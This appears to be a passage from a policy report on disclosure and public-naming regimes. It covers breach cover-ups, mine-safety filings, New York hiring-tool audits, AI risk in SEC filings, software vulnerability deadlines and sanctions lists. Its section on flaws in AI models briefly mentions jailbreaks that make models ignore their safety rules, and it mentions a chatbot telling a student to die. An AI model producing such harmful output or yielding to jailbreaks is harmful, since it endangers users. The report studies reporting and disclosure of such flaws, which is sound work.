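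Uber had the same reason to stay silent as the hypothetical developer that weighed reporting an incident against hiding it. This illustration assumes that an honest announcement would have cost Uber $20m in letters, lawsuits and lost goodwill. Paying the hackers cost $0.1m, but if the secret came out, Uber would bear the $20m plus the $148m settlement. On those figures, concealment was cheaper as long as the chance of exposure was below about 12 per cent. If public reaction had been fiercer and an honest announcement had cost $60m, that threshold would have been about 29 per cent.

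Sullivan's conviction may do more than the settlement to deter cover-ups, because a company cannot stand trial for its security chief. A single prosecution cannot show how many breaches stay hidden.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Unlike breach letters, which give people new information, the mine safety section of the 2010 US Dodd-Frank Act made companies repeat facts that were already public. Senator Jay Rockefeller had the section added to the act, which is mostly about banks, after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010.

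The section applies to mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They must list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also announce any imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when miners face an immediate threat, within four business days on Form 8-K, the form companies use to tell investors about important events. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had published the same information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection.

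*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not, before and after the law. According to their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, the law covered 151 companies. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent at their mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. The fall in injuries matters more, since a drop in citations alone might mean that inspectors had become lenient. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

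Two findings cast doubt on whether public anger after the disaster would have pushed the larger, better-known companies to improve even without the disclosure law. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends from 2000 until that law passed, and they had responded alike to a 2006 mine safety law, which followed earlier fatal accidents but applied to every mine.

The old website published the citations, but few people saw them. It ranked about 54,500th among American websites, and its records were organised by mine, so an investor had to work out which mines a company owned and add up their citations. The financial reports gave each company's total in a place where investors already looked. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the researchers called such filings "the billboards of the financial community".

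A company's shares fell by 0.41 per cent on average after it announced an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, though the median fall was only 0.20 per cent. According to Chicago Booth, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much after such an announcement as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment sold the most, so some investors seem to have cared about the miners as well as the expected fines. The evidence that investors caused the safety improvements is weaker than the evidence that safety improved. Safety may have improved because executives paid more attention to citations once these appeared in a document they had to approve.

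The mining companies also could not easily hide or soften the record. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and the companies' disclosures repeated what the inspectors had found. Most proposals for AI disclosure rely instead on the company's own account.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers decide whether they have anything to disclose. An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

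The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not forbid employers to keep using a tool with a low one, relying instead on the reaction of people who see the number.

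Few audits were public. An early count in Consumer Reports' *New Research* found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers. The completed study, *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only 19 published audits citywide from the law's first six months, and 116 by early November 2024.

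These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some use no automated tools. Others may use them but maintain that a human makes the real decision, which exempts the tool from the rules. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which case applies. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

Job applicants cannot tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is hiding a bad one, because they do not know which employers have a result to publish. An employer that withholds its audit looks the same as one that reads every application by hand. Employers therefore do not face the pressure to publish that should, in theory, exist when buyers know that every seller has a test result. Those buyers will assume that a withheld result is bad, and sellers with decent results will publish to avoid the suspicion.

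Employers with bad results have a further reason to stay quiet, because a published audit showing bias could serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawyer may well advise that ignoring the city's law is safer. The fines are small by comparison, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though they can build up daily. Most of the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, but other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below that level. The researchers inferred that employers were publishing favourable audits and withholding the rest.

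The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

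In a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office explained why complaints were a poor way to find offenders. Applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they could not complain about it, and the department struggled most to identify employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

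### AI risks in securities filings

The mine safety results suggest that disclosure works better in documents that investors already read and that carry penalties for false statements. American companies that file with the SEC must already describe the material risks they face, including those from AI. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

*Whose Risks Count?* examined how well these filings cover actual harm. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from the three main public registries and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. They had language models sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, and checked samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose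 that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Share whose type of risk the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Two incidents in November 2024 illustrate a gap in disclosure by Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned of harmful chatbot output in its filings and continued to do so. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent news outlets in Turkey by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings.

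At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, filings had warned in advance of the relevant risk for at least 60 per cent of system failures but at most 4 per cent of harms to society, so differences between companies do not explain the pattern. The likelier explanation is that faulty products cost a company money, while harm to the public often gives nobody in particular a claim against it. Event studies of banks and polluters found that share prices also react weakly to harm to the public. But the filings show only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so some companies may have kept quiet about real financial risks.

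Disclosure has improved for some harms. Companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 68 per cent of incidents in 2022 but in only 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For harms such as offensive stereotypes, the undisclosed share fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent afterwards, while for harms to society it fell only from 99 per cent to 96 per cent.

Companies gave little attention even to the incidents their filings covered. In 23 of the 1,901 cases, the company revised its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved, and in 33 it reported the incident itself. The 50 per cent figure overstates how well companies disclose, because a filing that warns of "errors" in AI counts as covering a wide range of events. Looser matching would raise the figure, but even if the researchers had accepted any mention of any AI harm, 26 per cent of incidents would still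 have been uncovered.

British annual reports are no more specific. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports by companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. But only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports described a particular mechanism behind the risk and what the company was doing about it. Over the whole period, only seven reports disclosed harm that AI had caused.

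A vague warning may even protect a company's reputation. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This makes sense if investors had already allowed for the risk, but it also means that a company can limit the fall in its share price after a future incident by adding a sentence to its annual report, without making its product safer. Earlier research suggests that after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

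### Three gaps in transparency laws

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out three fallacies behind laws that require developers to describe their training data. Each comes from overlooking a gap between what a law requires and what its supporters hope for.

The specification gap is the difference between the goal of a law and the information it makes companies disclose. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. If it does, a patient still can't tell from the summary whether a model was trained on her medical records. She would need a way to check whether a particular document is in the data, which the law does not provide.

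Disclosure laws are hard to enforce when nobody can check what companies report. Outsiders can seldom verify a summary of training data by testing the model, because a model may never reproduce a text it has memorised. No test of a model can show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Regulators may have to rely on complaints from workers or suppliers who know the truth.

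An impact gap exists when an accurate disclosure doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues cite research by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, according to which most people find mandated disclosures neither understandable nor useful. They also cite Zalnieriute, who warns that transparency can serve large technology companies by giving the illusion of real change.

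The three gaps help explain why the mine safety rule worked better than most. Congress wanted safer mines, and the rule made companies disclose violations of safety standards. Federal inspectors had already checked the facts, and investors could act on them by selling shares. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires a relevant number but does not ensure that employers produce it. The SEC's rules on risk carry strong penalties, but they require information meant for investors, so they do a poor job of informing the people AI harms.

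### AI incidents on Form 8-K

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, one of the filings that mine owners use. The item would be modeled on a 2023 SEC rule that requires a company to announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Examples of AI incidents in the proposal include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require the company to compensate many customers, and the loss of a supplier's model on which the business depends. Companies would also have to describe each year how they manage AI risks.

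Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. Almost all concerned business matters such as licensing deals, partnerships and financial results, which shows the need for a more specific disclosure rule. The researchers believe the SEC's cyber disclosure rule has led companies to report attacks faster and in a more comparable form, partly because of strong enforcement.

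The proposal would still miss many of the companies that matter most. Private companies do not have to file these reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote. *Whose Risks Count?*, with data up to September 2026, links OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Strauss and colleagues therefore want Congress to reverse parts of the 2012 JOBS Act. That law raised the shareholder threshold for registration from 500 to 2,000 and excluded employees with stock compensation from the count.

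A harder problem is the materiality test, which requires companies to disclose only what would matter to investors. Alphabet took in about $350bn in 2024, so a failure that cost it $100m would equal 0.03 per cent of its revenue. Its managers could reasonably conclude that investors would not care, however badly the failure had hurt the people involved. The Turkish news outlets would have been no more likely to appear on Form 8-K than in the annual report. One remedy is double materiality, which European sustainability reporting already uses. It requires companies to report their effects on other people as well as the risks to themselves, but none of the ten topics in the European standards deals specifically with AI.

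Another remedy is to let a regulator's decision trigger the duty to disclose, as the mine safety rule does. A mine owner must report an inspector's imminent danger order whether or not its managers think investors will care. An AI rule could likewise require a company to file Form 8-K whenever a regulator ordered it to withdraw or correct a system, or found that one of its systems had caused serious harm. The company could not then decide that its own failure was too small to mention. The incident reports that AI laws already require would give regulators some of the facts they need to make such findings.

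## Vulnerability reports with a publication deadline

Breach laws rely on a company to admit what went wrong, but in software security an outsider often knows first. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder privately warns the maker about a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or steal data. The finder often also sets a date for publishing the details, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw by then. The maker cannot hide the problem as Uber did, because the finder knows the details and intends to publish them.

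A deadline brings p, the chance of exposure in the first section's inequality, close to 1. Finders usually publish fixed flaws too, so even a maker that fixes a flaw promptly is publicly named, but it avoids a public record of having left the flaw open for months. The people at risk from the flaw are mostly the maker's own customers, and British financial firms lost the most reputation over their treatment of victims of that kind.

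### How the clock runs

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports since the late 1980s. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets out roughly these steps.

1. A researcher who wants help, often because the maker does not answer, reports the flaw to CERT/CC.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the maker.
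3. A 45-day clock runs while the maker works on a fix.
4. One to two weeks before publication, CERT/CC sends a draft notice to the maker and the researcher for comment.
5. On the agreed date the notice appears, and the maker or the researcher typically publishes one too.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day publication deadline that applies even if no patch exists. The date can move if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires a change to an industry standard.

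Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Google's researchers had previously let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). From 2021 the team waited a further 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, so that users could install it. A maker that promised a fix within two weeks after the deadline could get a grace period. If a maker missed the deadline, the report appeared in the team's public tracker with the label "Deadline-Exceeded".

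In July 2025 Project Zero began naming makers much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical detail (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may have a fix ready for months before phone makers include it in their updates, and until then phone owners remain exposed. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's running list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed several flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with deadlines on 28 January.

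This early list names companies without blaming them. Every complex program has flaws, and Willis hoped that the industry no longer finds their mere existence surprising or alarming. A company is blamed only if the deadline passes without a fix. This makes the policy easier to defend than most naming, because the company knows in advance exactly what it would be blamed for.

### Do deadlines produce faster fixes?

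*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), is the main study of how publication affects makers. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability information, and estimated that makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw became public. For example, if a maker had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, half of such flaws would remain open after about 69 days, compared with about 27 days at 2.5 per cent. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code secret.

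Flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay private, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. It also measures what happens after publication, while a deadline is meant to prompt a fix before publication. The best figures on that come from Project Zero itself. Schoen (2022) analysed the 376 flaws that the team reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, of which makers had fixed 351. The table covers 346 of these.

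| Maker | Flaws fixed | Within 90 days | After the deadline and grace period | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 4 | 109 |
| All makers | 346 | 294 | 18 | 61 |

The average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The deadline stayed at 90 days throughout, so it cannot explain the fall by itself. Schoen also warns that the samples are small and that the researchers choose their own targets, so a change in targets can look like a change in makers' behaviour.

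The comparison with the period before deadlines is more persuasive, because the same company's researchers reported flaws in both periods. By July 2025, software makers had fixed the flaws in 95.5 per cent of Project Zero's reports before publication. The team adds that one maker became 40 per cent faster at responding to flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team chose these examples itself, and software companies were also learning to patch faster for other reasons.

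Some of the faster fixes may come from delaying work on other people's reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, and Schoen suspects that Project Zero's fix times are better than average because makers know it will publish. A maker could therefore meet every Project Zero deadline while leaving a more dangerous flaw, reported by someone with less influence, unfixed for longer. The audits of face analysis software may have had a similar effect.

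### A public list of flaws that attackers use

A patch protects only those who install it. To speed up installation in government, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in November 2021. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, explains that to be listed, a flaw needs an official identification number, credible evidence that attackers are exploiting it, and an available remedy. Civilian federal agencies must fix listed flaws by a set date. Everyone else can read the list, but acting on it is optional.

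The catalogue names flawed products but not the organisations that leave them unpatched, so it tests the effect of public information and official orders more than shame. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports on scans by the security ratings company Bitsight of internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations. Organisations resolved half of all detections of listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The scans could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue.

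That gap exaggerates the effect of listing, because CISA lists only flaws that attackers are already using, and many organisations would have hurried to fix those anyway. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, Bitsight found in the same research that organisations fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed, but fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were on the list. The list seems to help most where organisations already had reason to act.

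Ordering organisations to fix flaws appears to have some effect beyond that of publishing the flaws. Edwards found that agencies bound by CISA's directive were 63 per cent more likely to meet its deadlines than other organisations, which on average fixed only about 40 per cent of listed flaws in time. Goldstein and colleagues report that federal agencies cut the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more by 72 per cent, compared with 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, so having to account to a superior may have been enough to prompt the improvement.

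The list also omits most of the flaws that attackers exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) calculated that an organisation that patched every flaw on it in December 2022, and no others, would have fixed only 5.9 per cent of those being exploited. Faster publication does not guarantee that fixes are installed faster. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, found that the average time from registering a flaw to publishing it had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, but fixing remained slow, although regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications were quicker.

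### What attackers learn

Publishing an unfixed flaw alerts criminals as well as customers. The complaint that waiting also helps criminals is as old as the deadlines. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in 2000, the security trainer Alan Paller told Government Technology that waiting for a fix would play "into the hands of the bad guys", because they did not need 45 days. He conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both those who wanted to wait for a fix and those who wanted flaws published sooner.

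Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research that compared attackers and defenders over 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine months, and defenders were ahead for the other six. The timing of working exploit code could give either side the advantage. Some organisations are always late to install patches, so some are harmed even when a flaw is published after its fix.

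Project Zero replies that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and it argues that anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. Fixes also tend to follow soon after a missed deadline. Project Zero weighs this small harm against the long-term benefit of vendors responding to every report with faster patches. The argument depends on attackers needing time and skill to turn a report into an attack, and AI has reduced how much of each they need.

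Publishing in stages can reduce the harm. The finder first names only the maker and product, then describes the flaw, and releases the most detailed material after users have had time to patch. Some organisations give early details to selected defenders, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days and allows VulnCheck to brief its own customers in the meantime. Project Zero generally refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

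### The flood of AI-found flaws in 2026

The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw known to one honest researcher would probably stay unknown to everyone else for a few months. By 2026, AI models could find so many flaws that this assumption no longer held. Two companies that search for flaws shortened their deadlines within three days of each other.

| Organisation | Days from report to publication | Change already scheduled |
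|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | |
| Project Zero | 90 | 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 | From 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| VulnCheck | 120 | |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. She argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the team has dropped the 30-day wait after a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) similarly justifies its change on the grounds that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

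A rough calculation shows why faster discovery by attackers favours shorter deadlines. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has already reported, their chance over 90 days is about 3 per cent, a small risk to accept to give the maker time. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the chance over 90 days is 49 per cent, and a 30-day deadline cuts that to 20 per cent. But if the maker needs 60 days to produce a fix, publishing after 30 days reveals the flaw to every attacker 30 days before the fix is ready.

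Makers raised this danger when Project Zero consulted them, along with two subtler ones. A harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more severe ones, and makers that had no hope of meeting it might stop trying. The team adopted the gradual schedule in response to these worries. The worry that makers might stop trying reflects a familiar limit on naming and shaming, the difficulty of reform.

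Small open-source projects, many run by volunteers, are the most likely to reach that limit. A project that receives four reports a week has to fix four a week under any deadline. A longer deadline only lets it carry a larger backlog, about 51 reports at 90 days compared with 17 at 30. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It also admitted that some severe flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave those projects another 30 days. This leniency may be humane, but a maker that sees deadlines pass without publication has less reason to fear the next one.

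Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites, tested the arrangements that October. The security firm Calif found one in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, independently discovered both, which shows how quickly someone else can find the same bug. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating a response with PHP's maintainers, who wrote the fixes. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that the effort to keep the flaws quiet until the patches were out failed at the last moment, and that many sites went offline as a precaution.

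OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for flaws that affect many products at once. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes how maintainers would first confirm and fix a flaw, then bring in affected organisations, governments and a wider circle of operators, and finally publish guidance with the patch. Maintainers would decide whom to tell early based on each organisation's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI left open how long the secrecy should last. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), a blog post from Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process that people run and trust.

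Users face shorter deadlines too. In June 2026 CISA replaced its directive with one that shortens the window for fixes to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. Inside Privacy reports that CISA linked the change partly to AI. Outside government, organisations are fixing far more flaws than before, but the share of critical flaws still open a week after publication has risen from 56 to 63 per cent, according to Tech Jack Solutions' (2026) summary of a study by the security company Qualys.

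### Flaws in AI models themselves

A deadline suits a flaw that the maker can fix, which in ordinary software usually means correcting some code. When an AI model gives dangerous advice or treats one group of people worse than another, there may be no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model, filter its outputs or change its instructions, and the fault may still return when a prompt is worded differently. Even for ordinary software, Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a maker to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Its new policy no longer makes publication depend on whether the flaw is fixed.

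Always publishing on a fixed date would avoid the same argument over AI models, but it would also punish developers for faults they cannot yet repair. Retraining takes time, and even the quickest company named in *Gender Shades* needed about two months. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose on that date how often a fault occurs and whom it affects, but to withhold the method of triggering it until the developer has reduced the danger.

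The same fault can also appear in several companies' models. A finder who reports it to one developer and publishes on that developer's schedule exposes the others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe AI researchers who asked them where to report such flaws. Often the answer was several reporting systems, with forms ranging from seven to 53 fields.

Researchers who find vulnerabilities also take a risk. They can usually test a program on their own computers, but the largest commercial AI models run on their developers' machines, so researchers need accounts that the developers can close. The image generator Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that it reproduced copyrighted film images, as he and the scientist Gary Marcus recounted in 2024. US prosecutors have been under instructions since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith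 security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still close accounts or sue.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other researchers, called for a standard flaw report with rules of conduct for researchers, and for a system to pass reports to every developer affected. It also called for developers to run broad reporting programmes with a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Without that promise, a researcher who threatens to publish a flaw has more to fear than the company does.

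Developers have adopted parts of this approach. Longpre and colleagues' 2026 survey of 12 reporting systems covers channels at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these mainly accept security vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content, but the survey records no route to publication for those reports and no sharing with other organisations. Of the 12 systems, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Only three, including Anthropic's, accept anonymous reports, and anonymity offers limited protection if a developer can match a report to the account that ran the tests.

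The survey also found that only one system advised finders what to do about child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess or send for any purpose. A researcher who attached it to a report as evidence could be committing a crime.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send a report to several developers, coordinators and incident registries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. The form makes reporting easier but does not set a date by which a developer must act.

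CERT/CC already accepts reports about any system, so its 45-day publication deadline would ordinarily apply to an AI flaw if it took the case. But Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about coordinators like CERT/CC. People post many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, straight to social media instead. The developer is then embarrassed at once, without weeks of private warning in which it might have fixed the flaw to avoid embarrassment.

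## Official blacklists and sanctions lists

A government that blacklists a company can forbid others to deal with it, whereas a researcher who publishes a flaw in an AI model leaves the developer's customers to decide whether they care. Such a ban could overcome a main weakness of naming and shaming, that customers seldom punish a company for harming strangers. A chip maker may not care about the people its customer's cameras watch, but it will hesitate to risk prosecution for an illegal export.

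### Bans, stigma and excess caution

In *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (2024), the legal scholars Packin and Jabotinsky distinguish a blacklist, which singles out parties for others to avoid or punish, from a plain ban, which prohibits a thing or an activity. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, banned ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023. A blacklist can hurt the listed parties in three ways: the law may forbid certain dealings with them, their names acquire a stigma, and cautious people may avoid them more than the law requires, regardless of their own opinion of them.

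In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods, software or technology. The department said governments had used NSO's spyware against journalists, activists and officials. The listing restricted only exports, so investors could still lend to the company. Yet its credit rating fell by two notches, and Israeli officials feared that Washington would go on to list the country's other makers of hacking tools. Packin and Jabotinsky write that investors may also confuse one blacklist with another and suspect a spyware company of laundering money. The listing was not the only cause of NSO's trouble, because Moody's had already downgraded the company in June 2021.

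Businesses may avoid listed parties more than the law requires without making any moral judgment. If a bank earns $50,000 a year from a listed customer but would have to spend $60,000 checking that each payment is legal, it will close the account even if it thinks the customer is innocent. Businesses may also avoid people who merely share a listed person's name, or whole countries. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, including some the controls did not cover.

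Packin and Jabotinsky also distinguish between blacklisting a company for breaking the law and blacklisting it on moral grounds. If a company has laundered money or committed fraud, they think a blacklist is useful but too weak by itself, because the company may treat it as a cost of doing business, so they would also punish the individuals responsible. If a company has only done something that officials consider unethical or undesirable, Packin and Jabotinsky want the regulator to explain first what it expects. They put the first Trump administration's campaign against TikTok in this second category.

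AI surveillance is hard to place in this scheme. Packin and Jabotinsky count human rights violations among the illegal acts, but a company that sells surveillance cameras may be obeying its own country's laws and working for its own government. The Entity List avoids this problem because American officials need only conclude that a company's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This makes listing easier, but it also lets the company say that it broke no law.

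### Harm without reform

Official lists can severely damage the companies on them. Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, compared Russian companies that the United States and the European Union sanctioned from 2014 over Ukraine with similar companies that were not sanctioned. In a slide presentation of the same title, Ahn puts the losses at a quarter of operating revenue, half of asset value and a third of employees. Companies in industries that depended on Western services lost more than others.

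A government can reduce the harm that sanctions do to its companies. In Ahn and Ludema's model, a country under sanctions may shield the companies it considers strategic, and strategic Russian companies did do better than others on the lists. Some research goes further, finding that Russian companies that could no longer borrow abroad shrank less than companies without sanctions, because domestic credit shifted towards them. The two findings can't both describe the same companies, but each may be right about the companies it covers. The second also points to a weakness in such comparisons, since companies without sanctions are a poor baseline if they lose credit to companies under sanctions.

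The sanctioned companies' losses do not measure a change in conduct. The United States and the European Union wanted Russia to change its policy in Ukraine, which no single bank or arms maker had the power to do. Russia kept Crimea and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The sanctions may still have had some effect, since Russia might have gone further sooner without them.

Sometimes nobody is in a position to reform a blacklisted service. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, over allegations that it had helped launder more than $7bn. Tornado Cash is essentially a program running on a public network, and Packin and Jabotinsky cite a report that it processed over $2m the day after its listing. An AI model whose weights anyone can download would present the same difficulty, because a listing could punish its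 developer but not recall the copies.

### The grey list

The best evidence that a list can change conduct comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF lists countries, but a regulator could apply the same procedure to companies. Its "black list" contains countries with serious failings and asks other governments to take precautions against them. Countries on its "grey list" have committed to fixing specific weaknesses within agreed timeframes, according to the June 2026 edition, FATF's *grey list* (2026).

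Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority explains the procedure in *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025). Uganda left the grey list in 2024.

1. After an evaluation, the country gets time to improve.
2. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan in consultation with it.
3. The country's leaders commit to the plan and its deadlines, and FATF adds the country to the grey list.
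4. The country reports regularly on its progress.
5. When it has completed the plan, the group visits to check that the reforms are real and likely to last.
6. FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove it.

FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026, it had found Monaco's action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). On 30 October, FATF removed Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It kept Vietnam on the list and put it on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

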